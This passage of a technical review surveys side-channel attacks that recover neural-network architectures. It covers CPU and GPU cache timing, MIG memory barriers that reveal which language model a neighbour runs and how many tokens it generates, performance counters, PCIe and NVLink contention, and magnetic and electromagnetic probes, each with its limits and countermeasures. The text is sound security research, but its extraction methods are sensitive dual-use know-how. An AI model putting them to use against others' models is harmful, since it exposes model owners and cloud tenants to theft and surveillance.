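The bottom row matters most for cloud systems, because most providers turn off the memory sharing that Flush+Reload needs. MKL handles small matrices in a single loop without copying, and Prime+Probe was too noisy to follow that loop. ResNet-50 has many small matrices, so the attack left 5.7 × 10¹⁵ candidates. Without the last module, which caused most of the uncertainty, 41,472 remained.

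The figures in the top row depend heavily on which networks count as reasonable. Yan and colleagues allowed 32 channel counts and 11 kernel sizes for each convolution, or 352 combinations, and 352⁵ is 5.4 × 10¹². In a 2018 preprint, they had started from more than 10³⁵ candidates for VGG and also ended with 16. The number of candidates left is therefore more informative than the size of the reduction.

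Even that number depends on the same assumptions. A layer with 96 channels, which AlexNet has, would show up as four strips, meaning 73 to 96 channels. That range contains no multiple of 64, so the attacker would have to drop the assumption that channel counts are multiples of 64 and accept more candidates. *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Operating in the Presence of Cache Side-Channel Attacks* (2018), a parallel study, describes the 16 as candidates "within a given network architecture". The method doesn't need a list of known models, but Yan and colleagues only showed it working on two well-known designs.

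Even with OpenBLAS, the attack could not recover some details. If m or k spans no more than two blocks, there is no full block to compare the smaller ones with, and the attacker gets only a range. For one ResNet-50 layer with an m of 784, the range was 524 to 1,536. Yan and colleagues often found the right value anyway by requiring neighbouring layers to have compatible sizes. They could not tell a pooling layer from a convolution with a larger stride, since both shrink the feature map by the same factor. In the last two modules of ResNet-50, the pauses between matrix products were too short to reveal which connections skipped layers.

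The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The victim ran on a single thread of a four-core workstation, and the attacker ran on another core under the same operating system. Yan and colleagues argued that an attacker could get a program onto the same processor as a victim in a cloud, but they did not try it. They also pointed out that a provider can prevent the interference the attack relies on by giving each customer a separate part of the cache, for example with Intel's Cache Allocation Technology.

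### Timing another GPU's cache

Counting blocks is much harder on a GPU. GPU libraries also divide a matrix product into tiles, but they compute many tiles at once. At a common tile size of 128×128 outputs, the example layer needs 25 tiles for one image. An A100 has enough multiprocessors to run all 25 simultaneously, so the attacker would have no sequence of loop iterations to count.

An attacker on the same GPU also faces a scheduling problem, because programs from different users take turns by default, so the spy isn't running while the victim is. Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022), in *Spy in the GPU-box*, avoided this by spying from a different GPU in the same server. They used NVIDIA's DGX-1, which has eight P100 GPUs connected by NVLink, which lets a program on one GPU read another's memory.

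Timing one GPU's reads from another's memory showed that the data goes into the shared on-chip cache, called L2, of the GPU whose memory holds it, not the one that requested it. A spy with only an ordinary user account can therefore fill part of another GPU's cache without running anything there. The access times fell into four groups, from just over 250 cycles for a local read from the cache to over 850 for a remote read from memory. The spy can thus tell whether his own data is still in the remote cache, which is all that Prime+Probe requires.

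Dutta and colleagues first tested how fast two cooperating programs on different GPUs could communicate this way, and reached 3.95 megabytes a second with an error rate of 1.3%. They then spied on programs that weren't cooperating by recording hits and misses across the cache over time. From these recordings they identified which of several known applications was running on the other GPU, and they report high accuracy. They also recovered the number of neurons in one hidden layer of a neural network.

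That is one hyperparameter of one layer, whereas the attack on CPUs recovered nearly the whole structure of VGG-16. Dutta and colleagues meant it as a demonstration and did not attempt a full architecture, so it doesn't show the limit of what such an attack can recover. The attack also requires access to memory on the victim's GPU, which a provider can refuse to other customers. The P100 is an old GPU, but the basic weakness persists in newer ones. *INVALIDATE+COMPARE* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated a cache attack on NVIDIA's later Ampere and Ada Lovelace GPUs that doesn't need a timer.

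### What partitioning isolates

Since the A100 in 2020, NVIDIA has offered Multi-Instance GPU, or MIG, which divides one GPU into as many as seven instances. Each instance has its own multiprocessors, part of the L2 cache and memory channels. Two customers in different instances share no cache sets, so neither should be able to evict the other's data.

Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Behind Bars*, tested this on an H100 and found that partitioning does stop Prime+Probe. They filled the cache of one instance and checked it for missing lines while a program in another instance read, wrote and launched kernels. Over 1,000 repetitions, ordinary reads and writes never displaced a line. The only exception came when a program shut down its connection to the GPU, which made the hardware empty the cache of every instance. Most programs do this only once, when they finish, so it tells an attacker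 little.

But the instances still interfere with each other through memory barriers. A barrier makes a program complete its earlier reads and writes before it starts later ones. On the H100, launching a kernel triggers barriers, which slow certain reads in all the other instances by about 0.7% on average. An attacker without special privileges can time these reads continuously to trace how often a neighbour launches kernels.

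Gu and colleagues used these traces to identify language models. They recorded 300 three-second traces for each of 20 models, with varying prompts, and trained a classifier on them. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications, was 94.3%. Guessing would have been right about 5% of the time. The classifier only had to choose among these 20 models, which were small, mostly around a billion parameters or fewer.

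Recovering individual layers from these traces looks infeasible. One run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, one of the tested models, launches about 19,000 kernels in at most three seconds, or more than six per millisecond. When Gu and colleagues had one instance deliberately send data to another through the barriers, they achieved at most 1.57 kilobits per second, or about 1.5 bits per millisecond. At that rate, even a cooperating sender couldn't mark every kernel, let alone identify its type. The channel that Dutta and colleagues built on the unpartitioned DGX-1 was about 20,000 times faster, but the two experiments used different hardware and methods, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much partitioning slows such a channel.

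The coarse trace could still be used to learn how the model was being used. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt phase has longer kernels and sparser launches, so the two phases look different. For GPT-Neo 1.3B answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the duration of the second phase gave the exact token count in 97.4% of cases. Gu and colleagues could estimate prompt length only to within about 15 tokens, and hardly at all for Llama 3.2 1B, because its prompt phase was too short.

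They also tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They could distinguish 20 known prompts of equal length with an F1 score of 99%, because each prompt used a different mix of parts and so produced a different pattern of launches.

The attack on answer lengths assumes that the victim handles one request at a time. If a server processes several together, the attacker can see when each answer finishes but not which request it belongs to. Gu and colleagues consider single requests realistic for MIG, because a provider with many users would give a model the whole GPU. Activity in a third instance also adds noise. When one or two other programs were launching kernels, deliberate transmission slowed to between 0.77 and 1.30 kilobits a second.

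The attack worked equally well on the H200. On the older A100 and A30, barriers also cross between instances, but launching a kernel doesn't trigger them, so the attack failed. NVIDIA told Gu and colleagues that its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate instances more strongly and weaken the signal, but the researchers did not test one. They also could not test MIG with confidential computing, because NVIDIA had not yet released the driver for that combination.

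MIG also leaves out several parts of the machine that other attacks have used:

| Resource | Isolation under MIG |
|---|---|
| Multiprocessors, memory channels | Separate for each instance |
| Contents of the L2 cache | Separate, except that a program shutting down empties all of it |
| Effects of memory barriers | Cross between instances on Ampere and Hopper |
| Cache of address translations (TLB) | Shared on Ampere; NVIDIA says Hopper fixes the leak |
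| PCIe link to the processor | Shared |
| The host processor's own cache | Can be shared |
| Power reading | Covers the whole GPU |

The translation lookaside buffer (TLB) stores recent translations from the addresses a program uses to physical addresses. According to Gu and colleagues, an earlier attack used the TLB to identify image classifiers across instances, but only while the victim was loading the model.

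The host processor's cache lies outside the GPU, so MIG does not control it. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes GhostAccess, an attack in which writes to memory shared between CPU and GPU reach this cache. The attack identified machine-learning workloads across tenants with over 99% accuracy. To close this channel, a provider would have to partition the processor's cache as well as the GPU's.

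## A second program on the same GPU or interconnect

Timing a GPU's cache takes a lot of reverse engineering, but a program sharing the GPU can sometimes get useful measurements from the GPU's software. In 2018, NVIDIA's software let any program check how much GPU memory was free and read performance counters, because developers need both to tune their code. *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) showed that an unprivileged program could use these readings to spy on another program on the same GPU.

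### Free memory and performance counters

The memory query returns one figure for the whole GPU, which changes whenever another program allocates or frees memory. A spy program could repeat the query about 16,000 times a second and record the size and time of each change. Naghibijouybari and colleagues used this against web browsers, which use the GPU to help draw pages. Pages differ in how much memory they allocate and in what order, so a classifier could recognize the front pages of 200 popular websites with a precision of about 90%.

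They did not try the memory query on a neural network. It would probably reveal a model's overall size, since 4 billion two-byte weights take up 8 gigabytes. It would reveal less about the layers, because machine-learning software often reserves memory in large blocks and divides it up internally.

The attack on a neural network used the performance counters instead. Each program can read only the counts for its own kernels. But two programs that run side by side compete for the same caches, memory and arithmetic units, so one program's activity alters the other's counts, for example by causing extra cache misses. The spy program therefore ran a long series of short kernels that used many parts of the chip, and recorded the counters after each one.

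The victim program trained a small neural network from the Rodinia benchmark suite using back-propagation. Naghibijouybari and colleagues varied the size of the network's input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons and recorded ten runs at each size. They reduced each counter's trace to a few statistics, such as its mean, slope and skew, and trained classifiers to identify the layer's size from them. The best classifier had an F1 score of 86.6%. The most useful counters recorded memory traffic, cache misses and stalled instructions, which is consistent with a larger input layer moving more data.

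The attack recovered one hyperparameter of one layer, in a network whose design the attacker already knew. The classifier chose only among sizes it had seen in training, of which there were 11 if the sizes doubled at each step. The experiment shows that a spy's own counters carry information about a neighbouring network, but recovering one layer's size is much easier than reconstructing an architecture.

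### Taking turns on the GPU

Naghibijouybari and colleagues used an NVIDIA feature called Multi-Process Service to run the spy and the victim at the same time. Without it, the two would take turns on the GPU (time-slicing).

Wei and colleagues (2020) showed in *Leaky DNN* that a spy program can learn about a victim program even when the two take turns on the GPU. The victim fills the caches with its own data during its turn, so the spy then has to fetch its data from memory again, and the spy's counters record the extra work. The amount of extra work depends on what the victim was just doing. According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, Wei and colleagues used these measurements to recover a network's layer composition and hyperparameters, with the two programs in different virtual machines.

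Naghibijouybari and colleagues summarized a whole run in a few statistics, whereas time-slicing lets the spy take a new reading after each of the victim's turns on the GPU. An attacker can divide this sequence of readings into layers, much as DeepSniffer did with its sequence of kernels. The resolution depends on how much work the victim completes in one turn. If it finishes three layers, the spy gets one reading for all three. Wei and colleagues therefore slowed the victim down to get more readings for the same amount of training, but a customer who pays by the hour may notice the slowdown.

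The victim in this experiment was training a model, while most attacks on architectures observe inference. A spy watching training has to separate the forward pass from the backward pass and the optimizer update. But training also repeats the same step thousands of times, so a spy who misses a layer in one step can catch it in a later one, and the backward pass goes through the layers again in reverse order. An attack that works on training may therefore do worse against a model that answers occasional queries, where each forward pass is short and the next may not come for a while.

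### NVIDIA's restriction on the counters

Naghibijouybari and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA before publication. Their university announced that NVIDIA planned a patch that would let administrators deny ordinary programs access to the counters (UC Riverside, 2018). UC Riverside's *Discovering new type of vulnerabilities affecting Graphical Processing Units* (2020) confirms that NVIDIA issued a security bulletin and a driver patch. If an administrator blocks this access, an ordinary user can no longer carry out the attack on the Rodinia network as the researchers described it.

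The protection is weaker in a cloud. A customer who rents a virtual machine is usually its administrator, so a restriction on ordinary users may not apply. The provider's GPU configuration then determines whether the customer can read the counters.

The patch, as UC Riverside described it, also did not restrict the memory query. Naghibijouybari and colleagues had proposed limiting how often a program can make the query and how exact the answer is. They tested both limits on the attack against browsers, using 50 websites. With an aggressive limit on the number of queries, the classifier still had a precision of about 40%. Rounding the answer to the nearest 8 megabytes brought precision down to about 7%, because a web page mostly needs small pieces of memory, often just 128 kilobytes. Rounding would hardly affect an estimate of a language model's size, since a model that takes up 8 gigabytes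 is a thousand times the rounding step. Naghibijouybari and colleagues expected similar limits to work for the counters but did not test them.

The bigger gap in NVIDIA's patch is that a spy program doesn't need counters. It can time its own work to detect contention, meaning competition for a shared part of the machine. The attack through memory barriers on NVIDIA's H100, for example, relies only on timing.

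### Delays on the PCIe bus

In 2021, Tan, Wan and colleagues, in *Invisible Probe*, used contention on shared PCIe connections to spy on a GPU that only the victim was using. High-end Intel processors of the time had three full-width PCIe connections, but a deep-learning server could contain eight GPUs, four solid-state drives and a fast network card. Manufacturers therefore added switches that let several devices share one connection to the processor. When a GPU fills that connection, packets from the other devices have to wait.

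The attacker works from another machine in the same data centre. The victim's server has a network card with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets other machines read a designated area of the server's memory without involving the server's processor. Many data centres use this for fast shared storage. The attacker repeatedly reads four bytes and times each reply. If the card shares a switch with the GPU, the replies slow down when the GPU exchanges data with the processor. In Tan and colleagues' tests, a reply took about 1.3 microseconds on a quiet connection and 9.6 microseconds while a large array was moving to the GPU and back.

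The victim trained one of ten models for 100 steps of 64 images each. Tan and colleagues collected 1,000 traces, trained a classifier on 85% of them, and tested it on the rest. It identified the model correctly every time. Most of the models were very different from one another, ranging from a logistic regression to Inception-v3, a large image classifier. But three were similar small networks, with zero, one or two pairs of convolution and pooling layers before a final linear layer. So the attack could distinguish some models of the same type, at least when they were tiny and among the ten the classifier was trained to recognize.

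Tan and colleagues also tried to identify the individual layers, but failed because they could not find where one layer ended and the next began. This is probably because most of the evidence never crosses the bus. One layer passes its feature maps to the next through the GPU's own memory, and PCIe mainly carries training data and commands. A shortage of readings is a less likely cause, since running the example layer on a batch of 256 images takes a V100 at least 0.95 milliseconds, long enough for about 100 replies on a busy connection and over 700 on a quiet one. A verifier monitoring an encrypted PCIe bus would have the same difficulty finding layer boundaries without another way to match transfers to kernels.

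For models that aren't on the list, Tan and colleagues suggested that an attacker could record many known models and look for the closest match. In a similar test on web pages, their system took a single recording of each of 100 new pages and matched a second recording to the right page 90.77% of the time, without retraining. The attacker still needed a recording of each page, however. For an unknown network, the closest match might reveal the family, which can be enough to build a useful surrogate model, but they left testing this for later.

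The set-up was favourable to the attacker, whose computer was cabled directly to the server's network card, without the data-centre switch that would normally sit between them. The attacker also knew which devices shared a PCIe switch. The server had an Intel processor, and Tan and colleagues expected more noise on AMD systems, where PCIe traffic shares an internal hub with the processor cores and memory.

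### Traffic between GPUs

NVLink carries more of the data a model produces than PCIe does, at least when several GPUs train the model together. In a common arrangement, each GPU computes gradients on part of the batch, and the GPUs combine these gradients before they update the weights. A model with 4 billion weights and two-byte gradients produces 8 gigabytes of gradients on each GPU at every step. The volume of traffic therefore depends on the size of the model, and the time between bursts depends on the length of a training step.

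*NVBleed* (Dutta, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) measured NVLink traffic in two ways. A spy can send its own data over the links and time the transfers, or it can read counters that record how much data has crossed them. Unlike the earlier attack that timed another GPU's cache, this one measures the link itself and doesn't depend on which data is in the cache.

The researchers used the attack to tell apart 18 applications. Ten were neural networks in training, and most of the rest were scientific programs. The best F1 score was about 98%. The attack worked with the counters and also with timing alone, so blocking access to the counters would not have stopped it. The researchers could still read link counters seven years after *Rendered Insecure*, which suggests that NVIDIA's restriction was narrower than it sounds.

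The resolution is similar to that of the PCIe attack. The spy can pick a known model from a list and distinguish training from quite different uses of the GPU, but does not recover the sequence of layers. Gradient traffic would be a poor source for that sequence because a layer's gradients can be small and training software often bundles the gradients of many layers into one transfer. The example layer has only 73,728 weights, or about 147 kilobytes of two-byte gradients.

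Dutta and colleagues found that the leak also crosses between virtual machines in a cloud, though they had set up both machines themselves inside a single instance they had rented. This is good evidence that a virtual machine does not isolate NVLink traffic, but it does not show whether a stranger could get access to the same links as a victim.

Researchers are still finding new targets and new shared hardware components. *PolicySniff* (2026) tries to infer an AI agent's internal state from its use of a shared GPU, and *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes contention between GPUs in host memory.

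### How often strangers share a GPU

All of these attacks require the spy to share something with the victim, and what that could be depends on what the victim rents:

| What the victim rents | What a stranger might share | Attack that could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a GPU, running alongside others | Caches, memory and multiprocessors | *Rendered Insecure* |
| Turns on a GPU | The whole GPU, at different times | *Leaky DNN* |
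| A whole GPU in a shared server | PCIe switch, possibly NVLink | *Invisible Probe*, *NVBleed* |
| A whole server | Only what the server offers over the network | *Invisible Probe*, if outsiders can read its memory |

There is little evidence that strangers share GPUs in practice. Naghibijouybari and colleagues assumed that a spy could get onto the victim's GPU and noted that cloud providers were still working out how to share GPUs for computation. Tan and colleagues found no public cloud that met the conditions for testing their attack on GPUs. They ran a related attack on Alibaba's cloud, using delays at a solid-state drive to identify which web page was loading through the network card. It was correct 91% of the time, but the attacker and victim were on the same rented machine.

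*PipeSwitch* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) described separate, dedicated clusters for training and inference as the dominant practice, with little sharing between applications. Sharing seems to have become more common for inference since then. *SGDRC* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that cloud providers often run urgent and less urgent inference services together on one GPU so that it doesn't sit idle. But these services may all belong to one company, in which case no outsider shares the GPU and can spy on them.

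Large customers have little reason to share a GPU. A language model with 70 billion two-byte weights is too big for one A100 and takes up several. Training needs even more memory, and a company that trains a large model will normally want whole servers. The networks attacked in the experiments were mostly in training, and large training runs are among the workloads least likely to share a GPU with a stranger. The experiments are therefore less worrying for these companies than the reported accuracies suggest. The customers most exposed are probably small ones who rent part of a GPU to run a modest model.

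A cloud provider already controls the machine, so it doesn't have to get a spy program onto it. It could time transfers through a PCIe switch even if one customer had rented every GPU in the server. Tan and colleagues point out that Intel's PCIe counters would not be enough for this, because they cover traffic inside the processor but not at the switch.

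## Magnetic and electromagnetic probes at the chip or its power cable

A GPU's power cable shows the boundaries between layers that Tan and colleagues could not find on the PCIe bus. Maia and colleagues recorded the magnetic field beside the cable with a $3 sensor and reconstructed each network from a single recording. They tested networks of up to 514 layers, counting every activation and normalization as a layer.

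Earlier physical attacks had mostly targeted simpler chips. *CSI NN* (2019), for example, describes how to recover the layers, neurons and activation functions of a network on a microcontroller, a small processor common in wearables. According to Maia and colleagues, such methods had handled networks of at most 23 layers and could need tens of thousands of recordings of one network.

### The signal at the cable

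The cable supplies the GPU at a nearly constant 12 volts, so the GPU draws 5 amperes at 60 watts and 10 amperes at 120 watts. The magnetic field at a given distance is proportional to the current. Ten amperes in a long, straight wire produce about 0.4 millitesla at 5 millimetres, which is several times the Earth's field and well within the sensor's range of 2 millitesla. A real cable also contains wires that carry the current back, and their field partly cancels that of the supply wires. The field therefore fades quickly with distance, and the sensor has to sit close to the cable.

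The sensor took 47,000 readings a second, or one every 21 microseconds. At the ideal V100 speeds calculated earlier, the example convolution would span about 45 readings on a batch of 256 images, and the ReLU after it about 22. On 64 images, they would span about 11 and 5. On a single image, the convolution would take less than 4 microseconds, and the sensor could easily miss it. Maia and colleagues used batches of 64 to 96 images for networks that classify full-size photographs.

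The attacker can find the sequence of layers without knowing the batch size, as long as the batch is large enough. The hyperparameters are harder to find without it, because a larger batch makes every layer take longer. In the abstract of the version published in 2022, Maia and colleagues list the batch size among the things the attacker knows.

### Labelling each reading

Maia and colleagues trained a bidirectional LSTM to divide the signal into layers. It takes in 128 readings at a time, or about 2.7 milliseconds of signal, and assigns each reading to one of 12 layer types. Because it processes the sequence both forwards and backwards, it can classify each reading using those before and after it.

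The training data came from 500 networks, some randomly generated and others variants of VGG and ResNet. The correct labels came from logs of when each operation started and ended, which software such as PyTorch can record. The log and the sensor ran on different clocks, so Maia and colleagues started each recording with a short burst of intense GPU work. The burst left a spike in the signal that they could line up with the log.

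A few simple rules then clean up the result, for example by merging neighbouring segments of the same type and deleting any activation that lasts longer than the convolution before it. These rules suit ordinary networks but could damage the reconstruction of an unusual one.

On an NVIDIA Titan V, the classifier labelled 96.8% of readings correctly. Convolutions account for most of that, as these examples show:

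| Layer type | Share of readings | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 75% | 0.99 |
| Batch normalization | 8% | 0.95 |
| ReLU | 5% | 0.91 |
| Fully connected | 2% | 0.85 |
| Sigmoid | 1.5% | 0.59 |
| Tanh | 0.8% | 0.65 |
| Average pooling | 0.1% | 0.50 |

Weighting all 12 types equally gives an average F1 score of 0.79. The method recovered the exact layer sequence for 40 of the 64 random test networks, and the normalized Levenshtein distance averaged 0.118 over all 64. The other 24 must therefore have averaged about 0.31, which means the method got nearly a third of their layers wrong.

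### Making neighbouring layers agree

After identifying the layers, the attacker estimates their hyperparameters. Maia and colleagues trained a separate small network for each combination of layer type and hyperparameter. Each network takes as input the duration of the layer's segment, the average signal in successive slices of that segment, and the same measurements for the next layer. The next layer's measurements help because a ReLU or normalization takes longer when the previous layer's output is larger.

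On 1,804 convolution layers, these estimates were 96% to 97% accurate for kernel size, stride, padding, input width and output width. If the errors were independent, all five would be right for about 85% of layers, and they would be right for every layer of a network with ten convolutions about 20% of the time. Maia and colleagues do not give a separate accuracy for the number of channels.

To improve on the separate estimates, they adjusted all of them together by integer programming, a method of finding the best whole-number solution to a set of constraints. If x* is the initial estimate of a hyperparameter and x its final value, the solver minimizes

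Σ (x − x*)²

over all the hyperparameters in the network, subject to these conditions:

- The first layer's input has the known size.
- Each layer's output has the same size as the next layer's input.
- A convolution's output is no wider than its input.
- Every kernel size is odd.
- Each convolution satisfies the same equation for output width that Hua and colleagues used.

The last condition is awkward because it divides by the stride, which is itself unknown. Strides are usually 1 or 2 and easy to estimate, so Maia and colleagues fixed them at their initial estimates. That makes the conditions linear, and a commercial solver can then handle more than 1,000 hyperparameters at once. (They treated dilation, the spacing between the points of a filter, in the same way.)

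An example with two adjoining layers shows how this corrects errors. Suppose the example layer, which keeps its maps 56 points wide, feeds a second convolution with a 3×3 kernel, a stride of 2 and a padding of 1, so the second layer's output is 28 points wide. The attacker knows the first layer's input is 56 points wide and estimates everything else correctly except the width between the two layers, for which he gets 54 from the first layer's output and 57 from the second layer's input.

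The estimates for the first layer already contradict each other, because a 3×3 kernel with a padding of 1 leaves the width at 56. If the attacker looked only at this layer, the cheapest repair would be to change the padding from 1 to 0. This costs 1 and makes the output 54 wide, whereas changing the output to 56 costs 2², or 4. He would pick the wrong answer. Adding the second layer reverses the result:

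| Squared change to each estimate | Padding 1, width 56 (true) | Padding 0, width 54 |
|---|---|---|
| First layer's padding (estimate 1) | 0 | 1 |
| First layer's output (estimate 54) | 4 | 0 |
| Second layer's input (estimate 57) | 1 | 9 |
| Second layer's output (estimate 28) | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 11 |

A compromise of 55 is impossible because an odd kernel with a stride of 1 can only change the width by an even number. The solver therefore returns 56, which corrects both errors.

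This works because the two estimates of the shared width were wrong in different ways. If the attacker had estimated 54 for both, the wrong solution would have had a lower penalty (2) than the true one (8). The method also treats an error of one the same in padding as in width, although padding is usually very small and widths can exceed 200. The accuracies of 96% to 97% are for the estimates before this adjustment, and Maia and colleagues do not report how many errors it removed.

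The conditions also rule out some real networks. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of physical attacks on neural networks, found that every attack on architectures they examined assumed square kernels. When they tested this assumption on a Xilinx accelerator, a 1×4 kernel and a 2×2 kernel produced very similar traces, with only a slight difference in timing. A 3×4 and a 4×3 kernel produced distinguishable traces, although they need the same number of multiplications. An attack whose assumptions exclude the right answer can therefore miss detail that the signal contains.

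### How good the copies were

Maia and colleagues reconstructed seven well-known networks on each of four GPUs (the Titan V, Titan X, GTX 1080 and GTX 960), then trained the copies on CIFAR-10. For six of the networks, the copies came within 1.7 percentage points of the original's accuracy. All four copies of AlexNet scored about 85%, while the original scored 82%, which suggests that the copies were not exact. Even similar accuracy is fairly weak evidence of a correct reconstruction. The four original ResNets had between 18 and 101 layers, yet they all scored between 91% and 93%, so a copy with the wrong depth might still match the original's accuracy.

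An attacker needs to train on the same kind of GPU as the victim's, but not on the victim's own card. When trained on one GTX 1080, the classifier correctly labelled 94.5% of readings from another in a different computer. Maia and colleagues also trained on five cards and tested on a sixth. Accuracy was 93.9% for a GTX 1080 when the training set included two other 1080s, but only 61.3% for the older GTX 960. They kept the operating system and GPU software the same, so these figures don't cover a victim who has installed an update.

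They then used the copies as surrogate models to create adversarial examples, with 5,000 attempts for each pairing:

| Victim | Reconstructed surrogate | Surrogate with the true architecture | Best surrogate with another architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98–99% | 98% | 97% |
| ResNet-34 | 91–94% | 92% | 91% |
| ResNet-101 | 84–91% | 93% | 82% |
| VGG-11 | 62–65% | 60% | 54% |
| VGG-16 | 55–77% | 74% | 87% |
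| AlexNet | 57–68% | 63% | 40% |

The reconstructions did about as well as surrogates with the true architecture. But an attacker who guessed a different ResNet would have done nearly as well against ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and a ResNet-18 surrogate fooled VGG-16 more often than a VGG-16 surrogate did. The exact architecture mattered much more for AlexNet. It also mattered for one of four uncommon digit classifiers that were not in the training data. Against that classifier, the reconstruction succeeded 88% of the time, while surrogates built on the other three succeeded at most 24%.

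Maia and colleagues compare their ResNet results with the 75.9% success rate that Hu and colleagues reported. The comparison is misleading because Maia and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, whereas Hu and colleagues used targeted attacks, which are harder.

### Hiding the magnetic signal

The sensor is passive, so the victim's computer can't detect it. Maia and colleagues therefore looked for ways to weaken or obscure the signal. The simplest is to process one image at a time, so that the GPU never reaches a steady load. Another is to run the network with unusual software whose kernels the attacker has never recorded. Software that fuses layers has a similar effect, but an attacker can add fused layers to the training data.

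The victim can also insert useless layers, for example by running a convolution on a copy of the data and discarding the result, though every extra layer slows the network down. The classifier labelled these layers correctly but couldn't tell that they weren't part of the network, because the magnetic signal shows which operations run and not where their data goes. Skip connections are hard to recover for the same reason, even if the victim does nothing to hide them. The signal shows that the GPU is adding two results, but not which earlier layer produced the second one. Maia and colleagues assume that networks are mostly simple chains, and their method can't handle complicated branching.

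Finally, the victim can run other work on the GPU at the same time. A stress test that kept the GPU fully busy distorted the signal completely. Lighter background work reduced accuracy to below 50% once it used 45% to 50% of the GPU. The classifier was trained only on clean recordings, so an attacker who also trained on noisy ones might do better.

### Fifteen known networks on a Jetson Nano

A probe over the chip picks up much faster changes than a sensor at the cable. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) used such a probe on NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, a small computer with a built-in GPU for cameras, robots and similar devices. They scanned the chip for the places that leaked most, placed the probe above one of them, and took a billion readings a second.

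The attacker already knew that the device was running one of 15 convolutional networks, ranging from a small MobileNet with 2.5 million parameters to an EfficientNet with 43 million. Horváth and colleagues made eight versions of each network with different random weights, using five for training and validation and three for testing. The classifier identified 99% of the test recordings correctly, so it had learned to recognize the architectures rather than particular sets of weights. A related attack, *BarraCUDA* (2023), targets the weights of networks running on edge GPUs.

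The high accuracy did not surprise Horváth and colleagues, because they could tell the networks apart by eye. The three DenseNets produced similar patterns but took different amounts of time, and so did the seven EfficientNets. NASNet took about as long as one of the EfficientNets, but its signal repeatedly dropped almost to zero. An attacker has to measure these durations on the same type of hardware as the target. MobileNetV2 was slower than the original MobileNet on the Jetson Nano, although its designers had found it faster on a phone.

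The 99% result may make the attack seem more capable than the experiment showed. The attack only had to choose among 15 networks, which takes just under 4 bits of information. Horváth and colleagues also trained and tested on the same device, with the GPU's clock set to 76 MHz, far below its normal speed. For a network that isn't on the list, they suggested running the first layer on the attacker's own device, then adding one layer at a time and comparing each recording with the victim's. They tried a small version of this on a network with three fully connected layers and could see where each layer began.

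### Building templates one layer at a time

Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, turned this idea into a complete attack on Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs neural networks in small devices. They wanted to avoid relying on a classifier trained in advance, because a layer's trace depends on the layers before it. In one test, they recorded two networks with identical pooling layers, but the convolution before the pooling had 8 filters in one network and 32 in the other. The pooling layer in the 32-filter network had four times as much data to process, and its trace looked very different. A classifier would need training examples of each layer after every possible combination of earlier layers.

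Kurian and colleagues listed these options for a single layer:

| Layer type | Options | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 9 filter counts × 6 kernel sizes × 2 activations × 2 strides × 2 paddings | 432 |
| Depthwise convolution (one channel per filter) | 6 kernel sizes × 2 activations × 2 strides × 2 paddings | 48 |
| Pooling | 6 sizes × 2 types × 2 strides × 2 paddings | 48 |
| Fully connected | 1,000 widths × 5 activations | 5,000 |
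| Total | | 5,528 |

Two layers allow 5,528², or about 31 million, combinations. The 28 layers of MobileNet V1 allow about 10¹⁰⁵.

The attack avoids this explosion by identifying one layer at a time. The attacker runs 5,528 one-layer networks on the chip and records a trace of each to use as a template. They slide each template along the victim's trace and measure how closely the two match at each position. The best match gives the layer's configuration and its starting time. The attacker then repeats the process with 5,528 two-layer networks that all begin with the identified layer, and continues in this way through the remaining layers. The number of recordings grows linearly with the number of layers, so MobileNet V1 takes 28 × 5,528, or about 155,000.

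Each layer took about 3 hours, nearly all of it spent recording templates. At that rate, MobileNet V1 takes three and a half days, and the largest network they tested, with 242 layers, takes a month. Maia and colleagues avoid the same combinatorial explosion by treating the size of a layer's input as one more unknown, estimating every layer separately and then making the estimates agree. This is much faster, but the quality of the training data limits the accuracy of the estimates.

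Kurian and colleagues tested 18 published models that Google offers for the chip, and recovered 99.91% of the hyperparameters on average. They recovered 14 of the 18 architectures (78%) without error, and the errors in the rest were small. In MobileNet V2, for example, they got one of 308 hyperparameters wrong, estimating 963 neurons in a layer that has 965.

The 99.91% figure does not cover the connections between layers. Adding two results or concatenating them (joining them end to end) leaves a recognizable trace, but the trace doesn't show where the second result came from. Kurian and colleagues could identify the source of an addition by setting the weights of earlier layers to zero and watching for a weaker signal. This did not work for concatenations. The accuracy tests assume the attacker guesses all the connections correctly.

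The published list of options also seems too short for the models Kurian and colleagues tested. Its kernels start at 2×2, while MobileNets rely heavily on 1×1 kernels. Its filter counts are all powers of two, but many networks use others, such as 96. Kurian and colleagues say an attacker can add options, and they presumably added some for their tests. Allowing every multiple of 8 up to 2,048 as a filter count would raise the number of possible convolutions from 432 to 12,288 and more than triple the work for each layer. The total work would still grow in proportion to the number of layers.

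The attack requires much more access than the one using a sensor at the power cable. The attacker has to load their own networks onto the device under the same conditions as the victim's. Kurian and colleagues also removed the fan and heat sink to bring the probe closer to the chip, and used a pin on the board to signal when each run began.

### From edge devices to data centres

An owner can take a camera or a development board apart in private, which is much harder to do with a server in someone else's data centre. In *Leaking at the Edge*, which describes a later attack on the Edge TPU, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues say that access to edge devices allows attacks that aren't feasible in data centres. This is a good reason to doubt that a thief could use these methods in a data centre. Access is less of an obstacle for a cloud provider, which Horváth and colleagues' review lists as a possible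 attacker, or for a verifier who has permission to install a sensor.

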